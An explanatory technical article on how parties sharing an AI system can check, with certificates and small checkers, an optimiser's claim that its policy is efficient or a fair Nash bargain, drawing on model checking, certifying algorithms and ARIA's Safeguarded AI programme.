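# Independent Checking of Claims That an AI Policy Is Efficient or Fairly Bargained

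## Several parties, one optimiser, and a policy said to be the best available

An AI system can act for several *parties*, the people, groups or institutions whose interests it should serve, even when those interests conflict. Two firms may share a warehouse robot, a group of hospitals may share a scheduling system, and states may one day share far more capable machines. Such a system needs a *policy*, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation. There are usually so many possible policies that only a program can search through them. The program that searches and then proposes a policy is the *optimiser*, which may itself be an advanced AI. The optimiser may also claim that its policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would give one party more without giving another less, or that it is the compromise picked out by an agreed bargaining rule. Independent checking means that each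 party can confirm or reject the claim without trusting the optimiser.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) reports that AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries in supply-chain contracting, radio spectrum allocation, legal disputes and diplomacy, where they propose a division that the stakeholders accept or reject, and that the divisions reached in practice cluster well below the best ones available. A party can judge whether it likes its own share, but it cannot tell from that share whether the optimiser passed over a policy that would have been better for everybody, because that depends on the policies the optimiser did not propose. A programming error, a search that stopped too early and a bias towards whoever operates the optimiser can all produce the same poor proposal.

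Few researchers have studied how to check bargained AI policies specifically. Most of the evidence comes from the neighbouring fields of model checking (automatically verifying a system against a mathematical model), vote counting, school admissions and cryptography.

### The claim in mathematical terms

The claim starts from a *world model*, a mathematical description of what happens when the AI acts. Here the world model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a finite list of states the world can be in, a finite list of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each possible next state for every combination of state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the property that the word "Markov" refers to. Each party adds a reward table, with one number for every combination of state and action. A party's *utility* for a policy is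 the total reward it expects over time, with later rewards counting for less. For party *i* and policy π,

$$u_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the party's reward table, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

In the running example, parties A and B jointly own a computing cluster. Each day the AI that runs it puts A's jobs first (policy x), interleaves the two queues (policy y) or puts B's jobs first (policy z). The situation is the same every morning, so the process has a single state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.8 a day for ever is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If the parties fail to agree, each falls back on a poor arrangement of its own, worth 2. The pair of fallback utilities, (2, 2), is the *disagreement point*. The parties may also randomise,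 for example by tossing a coin once to decide between x and z.

| Policy | Daily reward (A, B) | Utility (A, B) | Gain over disagreement (A, B) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8, 0.2 | 8, 2 | 6, 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.6, 0.6 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 16 |
| z | 0.2, 0.8 | 2, 8 | 0, 6 | 0 |
| Coin toss between x and z | 0.5, 0.5 on average | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 9 |
| No agreement | 0.2, 0.2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

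On a plot of A's utility against B's, the pairs that the parties can reach by choosing or randomising fill a triangle with corners x, y and z. In larger problems, the reachable combinations of values form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) relies on this fact for processes that run for a fixed number of steps. The same is true in the discounted case.

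A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other available policy makes one party better off and none worse off. The coin toss between x and z is not Pareto-optimal, since y gives both parties 6 and the coin toss gives them 5. The policies x, y and z are all Pareto-optimal, and so is any mixture of x with y or of y with z. Pareto optimality is a weak claim, because even x satisfies it while leaving B no better off than without an agreement.

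Bargaining rules choose among the efficient policies. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the example that is y, with 4 × 4 = 16. Moving from y towards x adds to A's gain but takes twice as much from B's, so the product falls; by symmetry it also falls on the way to z. One argument for the rule comes from a model in which two players take turns making offers. As the players become more patient, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, the split approaches the Nash solution. (The *Nash equilibrium*, a different idea of the same mathematician, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. It has little role here, because a single AI does the acting once the parties have agreed.)

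Other rules can give different answers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the best gain it could possibly obtain, and the egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Both agree with the Nash rule on y in the running example. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example where they differ from it, in which two agents divide a pie. One agent values its share *x* at *x*, and the other, which is risk-averse, values the remainder at √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution gives the first agent two thirds of the pie, and the other two rules give it about 0.618. "The fairly bargained policy" therefore has no definite meaning until the parties have agreed on a rule. The Nash rule's choice does not depend on the scale of each party's numbers, which is convenient when the parties do not trust each other. If B multiplied its reward table and its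 disagreement utility by ten, every product in the table above would grow tenfold and the rule would still choose y.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI* is the best-known plan in AI safety for attaching checkable evidence to a system's behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build it from three components: a world model; a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a formal proof, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Their scale of verifiers runs from ad hoc testing up to proofs short enough for people to read. They argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence, because testers can miss serious faults. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways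 around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle. They expect that regulators and outside observers could read a written specification and dispute it. They also expect it to help parties with little trust in each other coordinate, since a proof certificate shows that a solution meets a specification which all of them can audit. Their precedent is arms control, where nuclear treaties became possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. For AI policies this remains an argument by analogy. Of the eight applications they sketch, the closest to a bargaining problem is a data centre that must allocate capacity among its tenants in line with business agreements, and the sketch only names the specification, the world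 model and the AI system.

The framework also fits claims of safety better than claims of optimality. A verifier can test a policy against a typical safety specification, such as a maximum probability of harm, without looking at any other policy, but Pareto optimality depends on how the policy compares with every available alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimise further, whereas an optimiser searching for the best bargain does. They leave open what would count as evidence of optimality.

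Any such guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 90 per cent after a hundred steps. For systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand. A finite Markov decision process that every party can read is plausible for running a shared cluster, but much less so for a general-purpose AI.

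### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has been trying to build tools of this kind since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Before the programme existed, its first director, David Dalrymple, described a "bargaining solver" in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The solver would calculate every stakeholder's utility for each candidate policy and select a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, with any randomness coming from a publicly verifiable source. Stakeholders would then review the result and vote on whether to deploy it. The design includes a formally verified program to bound a policy's performance, but no certificate that the solver chose correctly. Dalrymple has since marked the draft as largely outdated.

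Bargaining remained a research topic in the funded programme. A call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the social sciences, law and related fields. Its open problems included which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances, and how to find a policy that implements such a solution. They did not include how a stakeholder might check that policy afterwards, although ARIA described the wider toolkit as a platform on which many actors could verify statements about AI systems. ARIA's 2025 *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams.

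By November 2025 ARIA had stopped the strand of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would arrive anyway. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director, and he remains as technical adviser. The programme's applications have moved to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. ARIA has dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as infrastructure.

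In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that the £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, and that the programme will end in late 2027. She also thinks a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", an agreement the original thesis was meant to encourage, has become less likely. Her open challenges include methods for aggregating preferences, bargaining solutions under partial information, and the trust that outsiders can place in a proof. Neither she nor ARIA describes a deployed AI system whose bargaining claims the affected parties check for themselves, and none appears to exist yet.

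### Answers that come with their own evidence

Algorithms research has a more mature version of the idea. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes algorithms that produce, with each output, a *certificate*, which is an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that output. A separate program, the *checker*, reads the input, the output and the certificate, and accepts or rejects.

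Their first example can be put as a seating problem. A host has two tables and a list of guests who have quarrelled, and wants no quarrelling pair at the same table. The algorithm seats one guest at the red table, everyone who has quarrelled with her at the green table, then everyone still unseated who has quarrelled with them at the red table, and so on until it has placed everybody. It starts afresh with any guest whom no chain of quarrels reaches. If no quarrelling pair now shares a table, the seating plan itself is the certificate, and the host can check it by going down the list. Otherwise the algorithm takes a quarrelling pair at one table and traces back how each of the two came to sit there. This yields a closed loop with an odd number of quarrels, such as Anna with Ben, Ben with Carla and Carla with Anna. Neighbours in the loop must sit at different tables, which is impossible when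 the loop is odd. The host only has to confirm that each quarrel in the loop is on the list, that the loop closes and that its length is odd, and doesn't need the theorem that every impossible list contains such a loop.

Checking a greatest common divisor is closer to checking that a policy is optimal. Suppose a program reports that the greatest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. Division shows that 18 divides both, and the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 certifies that no larger number does. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot exceed it. The equation rules out all larger numbers without anyone trying them. A certificate that a policy is Pareto-optimal must likewise rule out every Pareto improvement without anyone testing the alternative policies one by one.

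The extended form of Euclid's algorithm produces that equation, so certification is an ancient practice, and McConnell and colleagues also find a partial check for multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The modern line starts with Sullivan and Masson, who proposed "certification trails" around 1990, and with Blum and Kannan, whose work on checking programs drew wide attention to the subject. Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs as they stood, without requiring extra output. Mehlhorn and Näher did require it, after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms, persuaded them that programs in such a library should certify their answers. The bug was in the module that tests planarity, which means that a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The survey by McConnell and colleagues, whose journal version followed in 2011, counts more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including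 all the "primal-dual" methods of combinatorial optimisation, in which a second, mirror-image problem is used to prove that a solution is the best possible.

If the checker rejects, the user discards the policy, even though the policy may be optimal and only its certificate faulty. A rejection means that the optimiser has not proved the policy optimal.

### Three questions for each party

A LEDA user enters the network, runs the checker and reads the verdict, so a valid certificate settles nearly every question. With several parties, different people fill these roles. Someone has to assemble the *input file*, which records the world model, every party's reward table and every disagreement point, and no party writes all of it. Each party then has three questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others.

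The parties need to know whether the policy is optimal for the stated inputs. If the optimiser proposed a coin toss between x and z, worth 5 to each side, the even split might look fair to both. A sound checker would reject the claim that this policy is efficient, because y is available and gives each of them 6. Certifying algorithms answer this question, and their record in ordinary software applies most directly here.

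It also needs to know whether the inputs are those the parties submitted. Suppose someone alters the input file so that A's disagreement utility is 5 instead of 2. The product of gains is then largest at a mixture of three parts y to one part x, worth 6.5 to A and 5 to B. A certificate for that mixture would pass every test against the altered file, but B would get one point less than with the original inputs. Ammann raises the same difficulty for verified systems in general, where a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in front of it.

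Lastly, the party must be able to check the claim for itself. An "accepted" message on a website run by the optimiser's owner gives B only the owner's word, and a report from A's engineers is no better. McConnell and colleagues hold that, besides having a simple checker, the user must find it easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer. Even with the right file, a valid certificate and a correct checker, B cannot tell whether the claim is true if nobody on its side can run the program or knows what its acceptance covers.

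## What the certificate contains and how it is checked

To judge the claim, B needs a limit on what any other policy could achieve. The certificate provides that limit as a table of numbers, which anyone can check with addition and multiplication. In the running example, one positive number per party is enough to support a claim of Pareto optimality.

### Weights for a Pareto claim

Let $u_i$ be party *i*'s utility under the proposed policy and $v_i$ its utility under some other available policy. The optimiser publishes a weight $w_i$ for each party, every one of them above zero, such that

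$$\sum_i w_i v_i \le \sum_i w_i u_i \quad \text{for every available } v.$$

The weights set how much each party's utility counts toward a single score, and the inequality means that no policy scores higher than the proposed one. If the proposed policy were not Pareto-optimal, some other policy would give at least one party more utility and no party less. Because every weight is positive, that policy would score higher, which contradicts the inequality.

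Weights of 1 and 1 certify y. The scores of x, y and z are then 8 + 2 = 10, 6 + 6 = 12 and 2 + 8 = 10. A random mixture scores the average of the policies in it, so no mixture can exceed 12, and checking the three policies is enough. Weights of 2 for A and 1 for B certify x, since x, y and z then score 18, 18 and 12. No positive weights certify the coin toss between x and z, because y always outscores it.

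If weights could be zero, false claims could pass the check. Suppose that the cluster also had a policy worth 8 to A and 1 to B. With a weight of 1 for A and 0 for B, it scores 8, which no other policy exceeds, yet x gives A the same and B more. A certificate with zeros rules out only policies that are better for every party. Requiring positive weights doesn't exclude any true claim here, because the reachable utilities form a flat-sided solid, and every Pareto-optimal point of such a solid has positive weights that certify it. A Pareto-optimal point on a curved boundary may have no such weights. At the top of a disc, for example, the only tangent line is horizontal, which corresponds to a weight of zero for the party on the horizontal axis.

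### The test for the Nash solution

A Nash claim needs more than this, since x has valid weights too. The proposal must give every party more than its disagreement utility $d_i$, and with *n* parties it must satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i - d_i}{u_i - d_i} \le n \quad \text{for every available } v.$$

Each fraction is a party's gain under the alternative divided by its gain under the proposal. The proposal scores *n* because all *n* of its fractions equal 1. The claim fails if any alternative has an average fraction above 1.

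To see why this is enough, write $x_i$ for the fraction belonging to party *i* and take any alternative that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, so that no $x_i$ is negative. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means holds for all such numbers, and together with the test it gives

$$\Big(\prod_i x_i\Big)^{1/n} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \le 1.$$

The product of the fractions is therefore at most 1. Multiplying both sides by the proposal's gains turns this into

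$$\prod_i (v_i - d_i) \le \prod_i (u_i - d_i),$$

which is the Nash claim. The two means are equal only when all the numbers are equal, so an alternative that ties with the proposal must have every $x_i$ equal to 1 and give every party the same utility as the proposal does. Different policies may deliver the Nash solution, but the parties' utilities under it are unique.

Both the argument and the Nash rule exclude alternatives that put any party below its disagreement utility. Otherwise, a policy that left each of two parties 5 below its disagreement utility would have a product of (−5) × (−5) = 25 and beat y.

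A true claim always passes if the parties may randomise. If some alternative scored more than *n*, the parties could mix it into the proposal with a small probability *t*. Each party's gain would be multiplied by $1 + t(x_i - 1)$, so the product of the gains would be multiplied by about $1 + t(\sum_i x_i - n)$, which is above 1. The mixture would have a larger product than the proposal, so the proposal would not be the Nash solution. Without randomisation, the test can reject a true claim. For example, if the only two policies have gains of (5, 1) and (2, 2), the Nash solution is (5, 1), because its product is 5 and the other's is 4. But (2, 2) scores 2/5 + 2/1 = 2.4, which is above the limit of 2.

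With $w_i = 1/(u_i - d_i)$ the test becomes

$$\sum_i w_i v_i \le n + \sum_i w_i d_i,$$

and the right-hand side equals $\sum_i w_i u_i$. A Nash certificate is thus a Pareto certificate in which the optimiser has no choice of weights. The proposal and the disagreement point fix them, and the party with the smallest gain has the largest weight.

### One claim accepted and one rejected

Suppose the optimiser returns y as the Nash solution. Both gains are 4, so both weights are 1/4, and the test reduces to $v_A + v_B \le 12$. The sums for policies x, y and z are 10, 12 and 10, so the claim passes.

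Now suppose it proposes the mixture of y and x worth (6.5, 5), which is the Nash solution for the falsified disagreement point. Measured from the true disagreement point, the gains are 4.5 and 3.

| Alternative | Score if the claim is y | Score if the claim is (6.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 6/4 + 0/4 = 1.5 | 6/4.5 + 0/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| y | 4/4 + 4/4 = 2 | 4/4.5 + 4/3 ≈ 2.22 |
| z | 0/4 + 6/4 = 1.5 | 0/4.5 + 6/3 = 2 |
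| Limit | 2 | 2 |

The score of y exceeds the limit, so the claim fails. B can confirm this directly, since the product of the gains is 16 under y and 13.5 under the mixture. A claim of efficiency alone would have passed, because weights of 2 and 1 give the mixture a score of 18, the same as x and y.

### Extending the test to a Markov decision process

In the cluster example a party can go through all the corners by hand. In general a policy picks an action in every state, and with 1,000 states and 10 actions there are $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies before any randomising. The certificate replaces this list with a *value function* V, which assigns one number to each state. V(s) is an upper limit on the weighted score that any policy can collect from state *s* onwards. For every state *s* and action *a* it must satisfy

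$$V(s) \ge \sum_i w_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. At the starting state $s_0$ it must also satisfy

$$V(s_0) \le n + \sum_i w_i d_i.$$

The right-hand side of the state inequality is the weighted reward for taking action *a* now plus the discounted expected limit V for the next state. For any policy, including one that uses memory and randomness, $V(s_0)$ is therefore at least the expected weighted reward of the first step plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Applying the inequality again at each later state shows that $V(s_0)$ is at least the expected discounted weighted reward over the first *T* steps plus $\gamma^T$ times the expected V of the state reached. Because V has finitely many entries and γ is below 1, this last term shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Hence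 $V(s_0) \ge \sum_i w_i v_i$ for every available policy, and the limit at the starting state completes the Nash test. When the claim is true, a suitable V always exists, because the highest weighted score achievable from each state satisfies every inequality.

The weights depend on the utilities $u_i$, so a party also has to know that the proposed policy really delivers them. For this the certificate contains a table $U_i$ for each party, with one entry and one equation per state:

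$$U_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_i(s')\Big].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The party's utility is the table's entry for the starting state. Only one table solves the equations, so a false table from the optimiser would fail the check. The largest difference between any two solutions is at most γ times itself, and therefore zero. Without such tables, the party would have to compute the policy's results itself. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, note this drawback of offering a policy alone as proof.

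The cluster has one state, so the certificate for y consists of the three numbers V = 3, $U_A$ = 6 and $U_B$ = 6. The equation for A is 6 = 0.6 + 0.9 × 6. With weights of 1/4, the daily weighted rewards of x, y and z are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.25. Adding 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 gives 2.95, 3 and 2.95, none of which exceeds V. The limit on V at the start is 2 + 2/4 + 2/4 = 3, so the certificate passes. For the false claim, the weights are 2/9 and 1/3, and y requires V to be at least 10/3. The limit is only 28/9, so no certificate for that claim can exist.

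Discounting with γ below 1 keeps false utilities from passing the check in states that lead back to themselves without any reward. Without a discount, such a state has the equation U = U, which every number satisfies, so an optimiser could enter any utility. Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that verify systems with random behaviour, often work without a discount. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem in that setting by adding a table of distances to the target states.

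### The checker and its workload

The whole check fits in a few lines. The tolerance ε is zero when the claim is exact.

```
inputs:       s0, γ, P, r_1..r_n, d_1..d_n
proposal:     policy π
certificate:  V, U_1..U_n
tolerance:    ε

reject unless 0 ≤ γ < 1, every table has an entry for
    every state, and every row of P and π has no
    negative entry and sums to 1

for each party i and state s:
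    q = Σ_a π(a|s) · (r_i(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · U_i(s'))
    if U_i(s) ≠ q: reject

for each party i:
    if U_i(s0) ≤ d_i: reject
    w_i = 1 / (U_i(s0) − d_i)

for each state s and action a:
    q = Σ_i w_i · r_i(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · V(s')
    if V(s) < q: reject

if V(s0) > n + Σ_i w_i · d_i + ε: reject
accept
```

The checker calculates the weights itself instead of reading them from the certificate. The exception is a Pareto claim, where the optimiser supplies the weights, the checker confirms that they are positive, and the final limit becomes $\sum_i w_i U_i(s_0)$. The opening lines about rows matter as much as the rest, because if a row of the policy summed to 1.1, the AI would appear to act more than once in that state and the tables would overstate what it earns.

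With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 parties, the certificate holds 4,000 numbers, 1,000 for V and 1,000 for each party's table. The checker tests 3,000 equations and 10,000 inequalities. If every action can lead to any of the 1,000 states, the inequalities take about 10 million multiplications. The equations take about 3 million for a deterministic policy and up to 30 million for one that randomises over all its actions in every state. An ordinary laptop can run the whole check in around a second with standard arithmetic. A fourth party adds 1,000 equations and no inequalities.

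A good optimiser also avoids going through all $10^{1000}$ policies. For fixed weights, it can find V by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. A Nash claim is harder to produce because the weights depend on the answer, so the optimiser has to find both together. This does not make checking harder, because the checker does no search. The optimiser may have calculated V, guessed it or copied it from an earlier run. The source does not matter, because a wrong V can only lead to a rejection.

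### Rounding

For an exact claim, the state inequalities imply that $V(s_0)$ is at least $\sum_i w_i u_i$, and the limit at the start requires it to be at most that number, so the two must be exactly equal. Rounding $V$ up breaks the limit at the start, and rounding it down can break an inequality at some state. Ordinary computer arithmetic, known as *floating point*, rounds almost every result. For example, it stores 0.1 and 0.2 as nearby binary fractions whose computed sum is slightly above the stored value of 0.3, so a strict comparison finds the two sides different.

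To measure how often rounding spoils a certificate, Chatterjee and colleagues had the model checker Storm compute upper and lower bounds in floating point, then checked the resulting tables with exact fractions. Standard rounding produced many invalid certificates. They reduced the failures by always rounding in the safe direction and by moving each value only part of the way at every step, which kept a margin. *Exact policy iteration*, which works in fractions throughout and improves a policy until no change helps, produced no invalid certificates. Together, exact policy iteration and the best floating-point variant certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Fractions can grow very long and slow the calculation, but a checker that used them usually finished within seconds on processes with up to about 100,000 states.

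The parties can therefore submit every probability, reward and disagreement utility as a fraction, with 3/5 in place of 0.6, and let the checker compare without rounding. This always works for two parties, because their Nash utilities are then fractions too. With three or more parties, the Nash utilities may not be fractions. Suppose two policies give three parties gains of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 2). If the AI chooses the second with probability *t*, the gains are *t*, 1 − *t* and 1 + *t*, and their product is $t - t^3$. The product is largest at $t = 1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.57735, which cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers, so this claim has no exact certificate in fractions. With *t* = 0.57735, the policy that gives (1, 0, 2) exceeds the limit of 3 by about one millionth.

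For such cases the parties need to state a tolerance and know what it permits. If the final comparison allows an excess of ε, no alternative can have a product of gains more than $(1 + \varepsilon/n)^n$ times the proposal's, but individual utilities can differ by much more. Suppose the cluster had a further policy worth 6.3 to A and 5.74 to B. It would be the true Nash solution, with a product of 4.3 × 3.74 ≈ 16.08 against 16 for y. In the test of y it scores (4.3 + 3.74)/4 = 2.01, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept y. A would then lose 0.3 of the 4.3 it should gain, about 7 per cent, although the products differ by only half a per cent. Near the solution, the possible shift in gains grows with the square root of the tolerance. With two parties, keeping the shift to about a tenth of a per cent requires an ε of around two millionths.

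The tolerance belongs only in the final comparison. If the checker also allowed an error of δ in every state inequality, the errors would add up over time to as much as δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times δ for a discount factor of 0.9 and a thousand times δ for 0.999. An optimiser working in floating point can correct errors of up to δ in its own table by raising every entry of V by δ/(1 − γ). All the state inequalities then hold exactly, and the excess appears only at the start. In the equations for the parties' tables, the checker may accept an entry smaller than the right-hand side, because the table then understates the party's utility and the test becomes stricter.

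### Certificates for several objectives in model checking

The nearest published work comes from probabilistic model checking, where engineers ask whether a system can meet several requirements together. For example, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz ask whether a system can reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 while running into an error with probability at most 0.2. A policy that meets both bounds proves that the answer is yes, but proving that the answer is no requires showing that every policy fails at least one of them. A claim of optimality is also a claim about every policy.

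Baier and colleagues derive the proof of a no-answer from Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. It states that a system of them either has a solution or can be combined, with suitable multipliers, into a plain contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are the certificate. For goals $G_1$ to $G_k$ with bounds $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_k$, they consist of a number $x(s)$ for each state and a weight $z_i$ for each goal, where

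$$x(s) \ge \sum_i z_i P(G_i \mid s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s'), \qquad x(s_0) \le \sum_i z_i \lambda_i.$$

Apart from the missing discount factor, *x* is the value function and *z* is the list of weights. Such a pair exists exactly when no policy exceeds all the bounds at once. Some weights may be zero, so if the bounds are the proposed policy's own results, the certificate rules out only policies that are better on every goal. A full Pareto claim requires every weight to be positive.

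Their paper does not use discounted utilities, but they can be translated into its setting. The translation shifts and scales each party's rewards to lie between 0 and 1/*n*. The process then stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and, when it stops, moves to a final state belonging to party *i* with probability equal to *i*'s scaled reward for the current state and action. The chance of ending in *i*'s final state is then proportional to *i*'s utility. The Nash test has no counterpart in their work and depends on the argument about the two means.

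Their paper also covers *mean payoff*, the average reward per step over an unlimited run. This is close to the bargaining setting because every objective has its own reward table. The certificate again has one weight per objective, but it has two numbers per state instead of one. The first is the long-run average achievable from that state, and the second corrects for what happens before the average settles.

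Baier and colleagues wrote a Python prototype that finds certificates by linear programming with the commercial solver Gurobi. Whether the answer is yes or no isn't known in advance, so the prototype may have to solve two linear programs instead of one. They tested it on six families of models, including a shared-coin protocol, the allocation of network addresses and the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about sharing resources. The models had two to five objectives and up to 14,727 states. For every model, solving the linear program took less than two seconds on average. Building the program took longer, and more than a minute for the largest address-allocation model. Storm answered most of the same questions in under a tenth of a second, but without producing a certificate.

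They also extracted *witnessing subsystems*, parts of a model that are enough on their own to prove the answer. A small subsystem would help a party see which situations the result depends on. Finding the smallest one is hard, and many attempts reached the five-minute limit. The subsystems they found ranged from under 1 per cent of the model's states to all of them.

In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend the method to requirements about behaviour that never ends, for example that a server must keep answering requests for ever. Their certificate covers each stage of the calculation. It lists the regions of the model in which the system can remain for ever, proves that the list is right, and records which requirements the system can satisfy together in each region. Collapsing each region to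 a single state leaves a question about reaching goals, for which they use the 2024 certificates. They prove that a certificate exists exactly when the answer is correct. The new tool stores probabilities as fractions, uses exact policy iteration in place of Gurobi and checks the certificates in exact arithmetic.

Certifying the list of regions added less than 25 per cent to the running time for about 88 per cent of 167 benchmark models. The exceptions were models with more than 15 million states or very many regions, and some of these took nearly twice as long or ran out of time. On 165 questions with full requirements, certification often no more than doubled the running time, but a few cases were much slower.

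These certificates grow in proportion to the model but exponentially with the number of requirements, because they include a proof that no region satisfies a given set of requirements together. Deciding whether such a region exists is *NP-complete*, and most computer scientists expect no short proofs of a negative answer to such problems. Parties who state their interests as discounted reward tables avoid this growth, because each adds one weight and one table to the certificate, and V keeps one number per state however many parties there are. The exponential growth would return if a party insisted on a condition such as "my jobs must never wait for ever".

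## What has to be trusted when the checker is small

The bargaining checker takes fewer than twenty lines of pseudocode, so party B could read them all. But when a program built from those lines prints "accept", B relies on much more than the lines. The *trusted base* is the set of components in which a single fault could make the checker accept a false claim. The optimiser and its certificate are outside the trusted base because, as long as everything else works, their faults can only lead to a rejection.

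### What the bargaining checker relies on

The trusted base includes the *soundness theorem*, the mathematical argument that a policy which passes every test is optimal for the input file. If that argument overlooks the need for positive weights, a checker that implements it correctly can still accept false Pareto claims.

The code has to run the tests that the theorem assumes. If a loop stopped one state early, the checker would skip the last state's inequalities, and the optimiser could enter any number for that state.

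Before the code can test anything, a *parser* has to turn the text of the input file into numbers. Suppose that someone typed the row for policy y with decimal commas, as "0,6", and that the parser silently skips rows it cannot read. The checker then receives a cluster with only the policies x and z. The optimiser reports the coin toss between them, worth 5 to each party, as the Nash solution. Both gains are 3, so both weights are 1/3, and the limit on V is 2 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 10/3. With V = 10/3, x and z each give 1/3 + 0.9 × 10/3 = 10/3, which does not exceed V, so the checker accepts, even though every line of the pseudocode ran correctly. If the parser had kept y, V would have had to be at least 4, which is above the limit.

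Exact fractions need whole numbers of any length, which processors do not handle directly, so the checker also depends on an arithmetic library. If the checker used ordinary 64-bit integers instead, a product that was too large could wrap round to a negative number and turn a failed comparison into a passed one. A fault in the library, the compiler, the operating system or the processor can also change the verdict.

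The word "optimal" also needs a definition. If the parties write their checker by hand, the definition can be in ordinary mathematical prose. If they want a machine-checked proof that the checker is sound, the definition must be in a formal language, and the proof guarantees soundness only under that definition.

Such proofs are written in proof assistants like Isabelle, HOL4, Rocq and Lean. Each has a *kernel*, a core program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of a logic. Once the kernel has accepted a proof of the soundness theorem, B can rely on the kernel and the statement of the theorem, without following the argument or reading the code that the proof covers. The proof may not cover the parser, the arithmetic or the compiler, and B has to trust any of these that it leaves out.

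### The Isabelle checker for Markov decision processes

Chatterjee and colleagues extended the proof to the checking algorithm. They begin with four ways a model checker can go wrong: ordinary programming bugs, algorithms that are unsound even when programmed correctly, floating-point rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial solvers. A certificate can expose all four if the certificate checker is reliable.

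Their certificates rest on an *operator*, which takes a table with one number per state and returns a new one. The new entry for a state is the best value obtainable by taking one step and then collecting the old table's value for the state reached. A *fixed point* is a table that the operator leaves unchanged. When the values are probabilities of reaching some target, the true values form the smallest fixed point. If raising the input table can never lower the output, the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that the smallest fixed point lies at or below every table in which the operator raises no entry. To prove an upper limit on the true values, it is therefore enough to publish a table, apply the operator once and check that no entry goes up.

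Their small example has a target state, an inescapable trap, and a starting state with two actions. The first action leads to the trap, the starting state or the target with probability 1/3 each, and the second leads straight to the target. The certificate bounds the lowest probability of reaching the target that any policy can achieve. It assigns 0 to the trap, 1 to the target and 1/2 to the starting state. At the starting state, the first action yields 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2 and the second yields 1, so the operator returns the smaller value, 1/2. This is no higher than the certificate's entry, so the lowest achievable probability is at most 1/2. Any entry between 1/2 and 1 would also pass, but would prove a weaker bound.

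The bargaining certificate's value function V works the same way, because its state inequalities require that applying a similar operator to V once does not increase any entry.

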